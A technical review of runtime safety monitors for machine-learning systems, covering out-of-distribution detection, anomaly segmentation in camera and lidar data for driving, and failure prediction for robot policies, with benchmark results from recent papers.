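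An OOD detector could miss a much larger share of errors on a real route, where unfamiliar scenes are rarer. Suppose a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 familiar images and all of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags only the unfamiliar images, so it misses 50 of the 1,050 errors, or 5%. With only 10 unfamiliar images for every 1,000 familiar ones, it misses 50 of 60 errors, or 83%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis, energy and plain confidence scores, and found that they ranked differently on the two criteria. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags internal values outside the ranges recorded in training, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

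They propose fitting the monitor only on training images that the network labels correctly. One network mislabeled only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that stretched the recorded ranges. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with little effect on the share of its alarms that were correct.

### Why classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs

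Real detectors are far from perfect even at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this is unavoidable when a detector relies on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Training teaches the classifier to separate those classes from one another, but doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. If the delivery robot's network can tell grass from pavement by color, it can classify both correctly without learning any feature that distinguishes grass from duckweed.

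Li and colleagues trained a small network that recognized airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

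Uncertainty scores also flag familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Uncertainty scores separated the ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

These failures were common in a larger test with 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, plain confidence missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy and two similar scores each missed more than 60%.

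Li and colleagues separated two causes of failure in feature-distance methods. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which engineers could not do before deployment. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features seemed to lack some of the necessary information. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have reduced it.

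The other cause is that engineers don't know which features matter. Using the unfamiliar images to help choose a smaller set of feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on the other two, so features that reveal a canal might be useless for detecting metal grating.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings covering images, documents and text. A linear classifier trained on labeled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. But the gap was sometimes modest. On four document types left out of training, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifier with labels. These results are more encouraging than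 Li and colleagues' conclusion that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed.

Balachandran also found that a mistake in building a test can make a detector look useless. One detector had an AUROC of 0.33 on memos, worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar memos were in its training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.91.

### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

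Larger models did better in Li and colleagues' tests but still missed many unfamiliar images. On a difficult set of new classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 relying on plain confidence missed 77% of them, and the largest DINOv2 model, trained on a huge collection of internet images, missed 56%. Even with DINOv2's features, the linear classifier that had seen unfamiliar examples had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Detection improved sharply when a model's earlier training had included the supposedly new classes, but then those classes weren't new to the model.

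Li and colleagues object that ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty capture doubt about the right label, which should shrink as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of sidewalks and roads, that doubt would disappear, even though a robot could still encounter a canal. In a test with a Laplace approximation of one layer, more training data did make detection worse, until it was almost as poor as with a single network. The argument is weaker for deep ensembles, because deep networks with different weights can make the same predictions on every familiar image and still make different predictions on a canal.

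Outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images, improved detection of most new classes. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images. A delivery robot trained this way might be better at flagging rivers but worse at recognizing a sidewalk at dusk.

Adding an "anything else" label had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Combining feature distances with confidence did not consistently help either.

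### Modeling the familiar data directly

A generative model might seem to avoid these problems because it learns how common each kind of input is in the training data. Engineers could then flag inputs with a low probability density *p(x)*. But whether an input is more likely to be unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model trained only on familiar data estimates the density of familiar inputs but not the density of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centered on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, gives larger values lower density and reaches 0.92.

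Similarly, with real image features, deliberately worsening the fit of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score steadily improved detection. A diffusion model, the kind that many image generators use, detected photographs of unfamiliar species reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately even though it had not trained on them.

Density can also depend on irrelevant detail. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would give a typical dog about a hundredth of the density it gives a typical cat. But a detector meant to flag anything other than cats and dogs should treat the two alike.

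### When is detection possible at all?

Theory partly explains this difficulty. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that under several sets of conditions no method can reliably learn OOD detection, though they note that some of these conditions may not hold in practice. Perfect detection is impossible if the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar.

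*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing the remaining inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, so a cautious detector will reject too many familiar inputs, and a permissive one may accept unfamiliar ones.

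Detection becomes learnable if engineers know the minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, and every unfamiliar input is more than 1 away from every familiar one. After training on 0, 0.8 and 3, a detector can accept anything within 1 of those values, which makes it essentially a nearest-neighbor detector. It will never accept an unfamiliar input. It will raise a false alarm for a familiar input of 1.9, but more training data will make such errors rarer.

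Garov and Chaudhuri found that when the groups do not overlap, detection is also possible if there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either group can change. To calculate in advance how much data is enough, engineers also need a limit on how widely the familiar data spread. The researchers suggest that detectors may work on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have helpful properties like these. The delivery robot's engineers don't know how large the gap between lawns and duckweed is, and there may be no gap in their network's features.

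### Predicting the danger itself

Even a wrong output may do no harm. If the robot mistakes a flat patch of grass for sidewalk, it may drive across without trouble. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference between unfamiliarity and danger with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the resulting motion became very unlikely given the training data, but the small neural network controlling the cart still kept the pole up.

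They therefore built a monitor that predicts the dangerous event. A network forecasts the vehicle's next five positions, and the monitor computes the smallest safety margin along that path:

ρ = min (distance to obstacle − c)

The minimum is taken over all obstacles and all forecast positions, and *c* is the required clearance, which is 0.3 meters for a small simulated car in a hallway. The monitor raises an alarm if ρ is smaller than an allowance for forecasting errors. For example, if the closest point on the car's forecast path is 0.5 meters from a wall, ρ is 0.2 meters, so the monitor raises an alarm with an allowance of 0.3 meters but not with one of 0.1 meters. The allowance tends to grow when recent forecasts have been too optimistic and shrink otherwise.

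The table compares the full monitor with the plain forecast, which has no allowance. In the first two conditions, the researchers disturbed the laser readings that the hallway car uses to steer. In the third, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle encountered as many as five.

| Condition | Violations caught, plain forecast | Violations caught, full monitor | Alarms correct, plain forecast | Alarms correct, full monitor |
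|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 48% | 94% | 100% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the laser readings | 79% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | 82% | 98% | 71% | 59% |

The full monitor caught nearly all violations, usually almost five steps ahead, but raised more false alarms. However, it retrains its forecaster on data from the new conditions. Without retraining, it caught only 56% of violations when laser readings were missing.

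Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has an accurate map, the vehicle's exact position and a complete, accurate list of obstacles. Such a monitor could not keep a delivery robot out of the canal if the list came from the network that had labeled the canal "grass".

### Three monitors for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks whether each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (here a measure of how varied the image is) are within the range of the training images. An error monitor checks whether the network's logits resemble those it produced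 for correct detections.

The monitors' test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on. All figures are shares of the whole set.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
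| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The OOD monitor was barely better than chance here. The network was wrong on about 21% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 20% of all images and 38% of those the error monitor rejected. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted.

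The results were very different when the researchers degraded the images. The table shows four of the 15 conditions they tested.

| Condition | Network's errors | Errors caught, OOD monitor | Correct outputs rejected, OOD monitor | Errors caught, error monitor | Correct outputs rejected, error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
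| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In heavy noise, the network was wrong on four out of five images, so it was sensible for the OOD monitor to reject them all. The error monitor missed nearly all of those errors. The OOD monitor uses only the image. Dario and colleagues explain that the error monitor instead depends on the network's own outputs, so anything that disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too.

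In heavy fog, the OOD monitor also rejected almost every image, although the network was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they conclude that all three monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical systems. They tested only one simple monitor of each kind, so better ones might change the comparison.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for errors. The check discards an output if the internal features the network normally relies on are absent, even when the image looks valid and the network is confident.

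### Why engineers still check for unfamiliarity

A practical advantage of OOD detectors is that engineers can build them without examples of failure. For instance, *OLED* (2026) describes two robot monitors, FAIL-Detect and FIPER, that need only recordings of successful runs. This is consistent with the position of Guérin and colleagues, who also fit their monitors using only the network's training data. They object to how researchers grade monitors, and engineers can fit a monitor on familiar data and still grade it by counting the errors it catches.

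Engineers can count errors only in conditions they have thought to test. If nobody has imagined a canal covered in duckweed, no labeled test will show whether the monitor catches it, but an OOD score might still rise when the robot encounters one.

A monitor can also be useful without catching everything, for example as one of several safeguards that can trigger a fallback or alert a person, as Hodge and colleagues describe. But it has to beat chance by enough to justify its false alarms. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five OOD scores predicted a VLA's failures on familiar tasks with a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that such monitors also tend to flag robot runs as failures too early.

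*RAFAIL* (2026) tries to reduce needless alarms by also checking whether the unfamiliar part of a scene matters yet. It scores how unfamiliar each relationship between objects is, estimates how important that relationship is at the current stage of the task, and raises an alarm only if both values are high. For example, a mug in an odd position relative to the shelf might not trigger an alarm while the arm is still opening a drawer.

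## How well do the scores find unknown objects in what a robot sees?

In camera images, the best recent methods find 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects on the road while wrongly flagging from under 0.1% to about 2.5% of ordinary pixels. Plain softmax and energy scores do much worse. Unknown objects are harder to find in lidar scans, which are clouds of points measured with laser pulses. On one test set, the best method wrongly flags about 250 ordinary points for every point it flags correctly. There is little evidence about rain, snow or distances beyond 50 meters.

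### From one score to a map

A robot needs to know where an unknown object is as well as whether there is one. Anomaly segmentation gives a separate score to every pixel or lidar point. It starts from a segmentation network, which outputs a set of logits for each pixel, and applies an ordinary score to each set. With the maximum softmax probability, the score at row *i* and column *j* is

s(i, j) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(i, j)

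where pₖ is the probability of class *k*. The energy score works the same way.

Many newer networks output a set of masks instead. Each mask *q* has a probability *c* for every class and a value *m* between 0 and 1 for how strongly each pixel belongs to it. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, combine them before applying the formula above:

pₖ(i, j) = Σ_q c_qk × m_q(i, j)

Suppose an asphalt pixel belongs to a mask with a value of 0.97, and that mask is 98% likely to be road. The pixel's probability of being road is 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.95, so its score is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. A pixel on an unfamiliar crate might have a value of only 0.30 for the road mask and no higher value for any other mask. Its highest class probability is then 0.29 and its score is 0.71. RbA ("rejected by all") uses the same idea and flags pixels that are unlikely to belong to any known class.

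The network often labels the crate as one of its known classes. A typical driving network chooses among 19 classes, and its training includes no examples of "none of these". It also relies on context, and because a patch surrounded by road is almost always road in the training data, it can label a small box in the lane "road" too. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found that networks often labeled large unknown objects in lidar scans as pedestrians or vehicles. In one scan, a network labeled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty.

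Familiar objects can also be dangerous. A traffic cone is harmless beside the road but a hazard in the lane. Mu and colleagues therefore trained their network on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary background objects onto the road.

### What the test sets contain

Fishyscapes has two parts. Its Static images are ordinary street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and its Lost & Found images show real obstacles that researchers placed on roads. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes the two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The Anomaly track has 100 test images of varied unknown objects, and the Obstacle track has 327 test images of small hazards on the road, some taken at night or in bad weather.

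STU, a dataset by Nekrasov and colleagues, tests detection in 3D. It contains 70 lidar sequences with unknown objects, all recorded in clear daytime conditions. The researchers staged 68 of them and recorded the other two in normal traffic, one of which includes a bucket on a highway.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) added night, cloud, rain and snow. Its dataset has 12,661 lidar scans with matching camera images. It also tests whether a network still recognizes the known classes after a threshold has changed some of its labels to "unknown".

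### What per-pixel figures can hide

These benchmarks mostly report average precision and the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate. The second metric here counts pixels instead of whole images, and pixels on unknown objects are the positives.

Average precision (AP) measures how well the scores rank unknown pixels above known ones. Researchers rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. For each unknown pixel, they calculate the share of pixels up to and including it that are unknown, then average these shares. If two of ten pixels are unknown and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the AP is 75%. Random scores give an AP about equal to the share of all pixels that are unknown, which is often below 1%.

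Both figures count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Suppose a test contains a mattress that covers 19,600 pixels and a brick that covers 400. A detector that finds the whole mattress and none of the brick has a true-positive rate of 98%.

Component measures avoid this by treating each connected patch as one object, whatever its size. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reported both kinds of measure on video sequences from Lost & Found. The component F1 score below penalizes missed objects and false patches. The maximum logit score uses the highest logit without a softmax, and CC-SAM2 is the paper's own video method.

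| Method | AP | False-positive rate | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.3% | 56.1% | 35.6% |
| Energy | 6.2% | 78.7% | 25.7% |
| Maximum logit | 10.4% | 36.1% | 44.3% |
| RbA | 43.0% | 94.4% | 7.5% |
| CC-SAM2 | 57.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% |

CC-SAM2 had by far the highest pixel-level AP of these five, but plain softmax had more than twice its component score, which measures how well a method finds whole objects. A team that cares about whole objects would therefore choose a different method from a team that looks only at pixel scores.

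Even component scores leave out the smallest objects. Rai and colleagues removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels, about 15 by 15, from this test, and STU excludes objects with fewer than five lidar points.

### Results on camera images

The table compares older methods with the highest AP that Mu and colleagues list for each test. The standardized maximum logit adjusts the top logit for the values typical of its class. PEBAL trains a network to give unknown objects high energy, so it is more than a plain energy score.

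| Test set | Older method | AP | False-positive rate | Best listed method | AP | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Standardized maximum logit | 48.7% | 16.8% | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Standardized maximum logit | 36.6% | 14.5% | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan Anomaly | PEBAL | 49.1% | 40.8% | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
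| SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle | PEBAL | 5.0% | 12.7% | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |

This is a large improvement since 2021 and 2022, but no method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD, which compares features with stored examples of each known class, leads on Lost & Found but has a false-positive rate of 54% on the Anomaly track. LARAD has an AP of only 77.8% on Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the way it relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. LARAD also wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

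Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the test sets have similar names. RbA has an AP of 70.8% on the Fishyscapes version of Lost & Found but 43.0% on the video sequences that Rai and colleagues selected from the same source.

### What happens outside the road

Driving benchmarks usually score only the road and sidewalk and ignore the rest of the image. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) scored a small version of PixOOD both ways on Lost & Found. In the road region, it had a false-positive rate of 1.81% and an average precision of 87.5%. Over the whole frame, the false-positive rate rose to 70.49% and the average precision fell to 0.2%.

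Each frame is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million pixels. A rate of 70.49% means about 1.5 million falsely flagged pixels per frame. If the road region fills 40% of the frame, a rate of 1.81% means about 15,000. Those pixels could form 67 patches of 15 by 15 pixels, the size of the smallest obstacles in the test by Rai and colleagues. In practice, false alarms may form fewer, larger patches, but a robot that stopped for any flagged patch on the road could still stop often.

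Ignoring alarms outside the road would remove most of them, but the robot would first have to know where the road is. Yan and Elger draw an outline around the area that the network labels "road" and look for gaps inside it. They then use CLIP, which matches images with text, to reject gaps that look like cars, people or other known classes. This approach needs no retraining, but it cannot find a crate that the network has labeled "road", because the crate leaves no gap.

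### Results in lidar scans

Unknown objects are much rarer in lidar data. A scan in STU has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to unknown objects. The table gives results on STU's validation set and the DriveOSS test set. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) lists the STU results. The softmax and energy rows both use the lidar network LCPS.

| Test set | Method | AP | False-positive rate |
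|---|---|---|---|
| STU | Maximum logit | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| STU | Deep ensemble | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| STU | REL | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| STU | LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| STU | ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| DriveOSS | Maximum softmax | 1.1% | 47.3% |
| DriveOSS | Energy | 0.4% | 82.6% |
| DriveOSS | LIDO | 4.4% | 32.7% |

REL, from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), trains on artificial outliers. LIDO models the features of the known classes, and ReinSeg adds information from eight cameras to LIDO's features.

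Only 0.045% of the points are unknown, so ReinSeg's AP is almost 800 times what random scores would achieve. But at the 95% threshold, it flags about 10,500 ordinary points per scan along with about 42 unknown ones.

The cameras account for only a small part of the drop in false positives from LIDO to ReinSeg. Adapting LIDO to STU's lidar data, without any images, cut Zhang and colleagues' false positive rate from 34.9% to 12.9%. When they replaced the images with learned content that was the same for every scene, the rate was 10.7%, compared with 10.6% for the full method. Real images helped the ranking more, raising AP from 33.5% to 35.7%.

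Adding cameras didn't reliably help on DriveOSS either. With an added camera, one network recognized known classes much better on familiar routes, but the AUROC of its energy score fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Results also depended heavily on which network supplied the logits, with the AUROC of maximum softmax ranging from 0.26, far worse than guessing, to 0.79.

A score with a high AP can also have a useless threshold. On DriveOSS, RbA had the highest AP, 12.6%, but its false-positive rate was 100% at the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown points. Some unknown points scored as low as the most ordinary ones, so that threshold flagged everything.

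Yan and colleagues also chose each method's threshold on validation scans and applied it unchanged to the test scans. Of all the points that LIDO flagged or that were truly unknown, only 1.07% were both. Maximum softmax, used with a network called P3Former, marked nearly all the road as "unknown" at its chosen threshold, which cut the overlap between predicted and actual road from 54% to 0.03%.

### Distance, size and weather

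Lidar points spread out with distance, so an object that returns 45 points at 10 meters returns only about five at 30 meters, the minimum for STU to count it. STU's labels extend to 150 meters, but its evaluation covers only the first 50 meters because one of its main training datasets has no labels beyond that. Fifty meters is ample for a delivery robot at walking pace, but a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour and slowing at 7 meters per second squared needs about 55 meters to stop, even if it starts braking instantly.

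ReinSeg's cameras improved average precision (AP) at every distance tested within that limit, including by about six percentage points at both 2.5 to 10 meters and 10 to 20 meters.

Shrinking images to save time also makes small objects harder to detect. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on railway images with artificial obstacles. With features from DINOv3, AP fell from 56.8% at a width of 1,792 pixels to 10.6% at 640. DINOv3 divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. At the smaller size, each patch covers about 62 by 62 pixels of the original image, so a small obstacle can share a patch with the track around it. With the older DINOv2, which uses slightly smaller patches, AP fell only from 43.6% to 39.5%.

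Results in bad weather matter because vehicles have crashed in glare and fog, but the benchmarks provide few such results. DriveOSS includes rain and snow, but Yan and colleagues report only scores pooled over all conditions. Their rainy scans have visibly fewer returns from the road surface, and the DriveOSS training set has only one sequence each for night, rain and snow. In videos from India, every method that Rai and colleagues showed produced many false positives, and they saw more at night. Their networks were trained on German streets, so the night videos differed from the training data in location as well as lighting.

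### Running on a moving robot

A map that arrives late may not prevent a collision. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) put a detector on a Duckiebot, a small robot car, and stopped the motors when the detector raised an alarm. The operating system did not guarantee that the detector would finish on time, and some detector runs took far longer than usual. Five of the robot's runs ended in collisions, and before each collision at least two detector runs had taken longer than the median.

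*Demo Abstract* (2022) used a system with real-time scheduling on the same kind of robot. The out-of-distribution detector triggered an emergency stop when researchers dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow. Without confetti, the robot reached the end of the track with no false alarm. The detector responded within 800 milliseconds. With a delay of 800 milliseconds, a delivery robot moving at 2 meters per second and slowing at 2 meters per second squared would need 2.6 meters to stop. Running the detector also drastically slowed the robot's object detector, because the two shared a processor and only 2 gigabytes of memory.

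Newer hardware and software are much faster. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD's speed on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots, from about 4 to 75 frames per second, mainly by moving a slow calculation to the graphics chip and compiling the network for that hardware. They measured this speed on images 640 pixels wide, but the 1.81% false-positive rate comes from full-size images. At 640 pixels, the false-positive rate was 37.4% on the railway test, which scores the whole frame.

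Video can also improve detection, since a real obstacle should appear in consecutive frames. CC-SAM2 adapts SAM 2, a large pretrained model that tracks objects through video. On a set of long driving videos, it had a false-positive rate of 3.9%, compared with 64.6% for Mask2Anomaly, which uses single frames. But its AP was only 2.1%, and every method tested had a component F1 score below 0.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from using several frames, because CC-SAM2 started from a much more extensively trained model. On another set of videos, increasing its input from two frames to eight cut the AP from 65.3% to 16.9%. Those frames were about a third of a second apart. Rai and colleagues suspect that longer inputs would help more at higher frame rates.

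### Inputs, activations or outputs?

The 2025 survey by Schotschneider and colleagues found activation monitors informative but resource-intensive, and output monitors simple but unreliable when the network is confidently wrong. It also covers monitors that read the input image or scan, which catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler problems, such as rare environmental conditions.

The survey links activation monitors most strongly to OOD errors, followed by output monitors and then input monitors. This ranking is based on which errors published methods address, not on a direct comparison of their accuracy. Half of the 16 studies in the survey's main table use MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images of digits or single objects.

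An input monitor that measures overall brightness or contrast could notice a dirty lens, but it would probably miss a brick that covers 400 of an image's two million pixels. Activation monitors can be more useful for finding such objects. One method in the survey, designed to find objects that a lidar detector has missed, worked better with the network's earlier layers than with its final one.

DriveOSS compares activations and outputs more directly. LIDO, which uses internal features, had a false-positive rate of 32.7%, against 45.9% for the best output score. LIDO took 68 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, within the range of 51 to 104 for the other lidar networks. Output scores added at most a quarter of a millisecond to those times, so a robot that already runs a segmentation network can compute one with almost no extra delay.

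## Can a monitor warn that a robot policy is about to fail?

Monitors can often tell a failed run from a successful one by the time it ends, but there is much less evidence that they give early warning. In a simulated comparison from October 2026, five monitors with a false-positive rate of 5% caught between 0% and 11% of failures in the first quarter of a run, and between 33% and 77% by its end. Some of the reported accuracy also comes from how researchers test the monitors. Successful runs usually stop early and failed ones continue to the time limit, so a simple timer can score as well as a monitor that uses cameras.

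### Plans that contradict each other

Many robot policies output a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the policy generates a new one. If each chunk covers 16 steps and the robot carries out the first eight, the second half of the old chunk covers the same period as the first half of the new one. If the old chunk steers the robot to the left of a post and the new one steers it to the right, the robot may hit the post.

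Agia uses this kind of disagreement in a monitor called Sentinel. Its first component, STAC, samples a batch of chunks each time the policy plans and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new batches over the period they share. It adds up these distances from the start of the run:

ηₜ = Σᵢ D(old batchᵢ, new batchᵢ)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs. It compares batches of chunks because a policy may have two good options. If half of the chunks in each batch pass on the left and half on the right, *D* is close to zero, even though two individual chunks could differ completely.

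A policy can also fail consistently, for example by standing still or by steadily placing an object in the wrong spot. Sentinel's second component therefore gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers acceptable because these failures develop slowly.

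In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. One version of STAC caught 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes. Monitors that measured how much the images resembled those from successful runs caught every failure but also flagged every success. On tests where most failures were consistent rather than erratic, STAC caught only 44%, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%.

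Agia also tested Sentinel on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair. STAC caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Agia notes that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

### Observations unlike those of successful runs

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy for putting a square on a peg. The policy sometimes dropped the square early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. Because failures vary so much, the paper's method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs.

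Its best score, logpZO, comes from a flow-matching network like those that turn random noise into actions in many VLAs. Here the network works in the opposite direction. It learns to turn observations from successful runs into lists of numbers *z* that look like draws from a standard bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the center, so the score is the squared length of the list:

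s = ‖z‖²

For example, if two numbers represent each observation, a familiar one might become (0.6, −0.8), which scores 1, and an unfamiliar one might become (3, 4), which scores 25. The threshold varies over the run, because a grasp may normally produce higher scores than a movement through empty space. Xu and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs.

This is an OOD score, so it can raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs, which are often harmless, as described earlier. In one real-robot test, a policy trained to clean up spills with white and gray towels received a green one. The policy could still succeed, and an alarm during a successful run would have been false.

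### Two signals before an alarm

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor meant to reduce such false alarms. It warns of failure only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also unclear.

The first signal uses random network distillation. Engineers create a network *g* with random weights and freeze it, then train a second network *f* to copy its outputs on observations *o* from successful runs. The copy is accurate on similar observations, but nothing has trained it to be accurate elsewhere, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score:

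s = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

For the second signal, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the movements at each future step into bins, and computes their entropy. Variance would be misleading because it can fall as the movements become less predictable. Suppose a policy has two clear ways around an obstacle, so half of the sampled movements go one unit left and half go one unit right. The variance is 1 and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy has no clear plan and the movements are spread evenly over eight bins between those two points, the variance falls to 0.33 but the entropy rises to log 8, or 2.08.

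FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Across three simulated and two real tasks, this caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. Raising an alarm when either total alone exceeded its threshold caught every failure but wrongly flagged 95% of successes.

Römer and colleagues also proposed a measure that rewards early alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, which is the share of successful runs without an alarm. Their time-weighted accuracy instead gives each caught failure a credit of 1 − DT, where DT is the detection time as a fraction of the maximum run length. A monitor that catches every failure at DT = 0.8 and never raises a false alarm has a balanced accuracy of 1 but a time-weighted accuracy of (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. A monitor that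 never raises an alarm gets 0.5 on both measures.

FIPER had the highest average balanced accuracy (0.78) and time-weighted accuracy (0.65) of the methods compared. Its average detection time was 0.30, counting only the failures it detected.

### Learning from labeled failures

*SAFE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to FAIL-Detect and trains a classifier on both successful and failed runs. At each step it takes the VLA's internal features *e* from the final layer, and a small network *g* followed by a logistic function σ turns them into a number between 0 and 1. The score is the running total:

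sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. It needs only the outcome of each run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. Another version uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

The method came from a plot of the features of π0-FAST, a VLA, on ten simulated tasks. Failing runs from different tasks fell into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". One run entered it after the robot dropped a pot. If different tasks do share this region, a classifier trained on some tasks should work on others.

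On tasks left out of the classifier's training, the simple network had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of policy and simulator. The best alternative, which measured distances to features from successful runs, had 0.74. Scores based on action probabilities had 0.54 to 0.62.

Much of SAFE's lead came from one combination, where it scored 0.85 and the best alternative scored 0.75. STAC did slightly better than both versions of SAFE with π0-FAST, and the variance of sampled actions did slightly better than both with π0.

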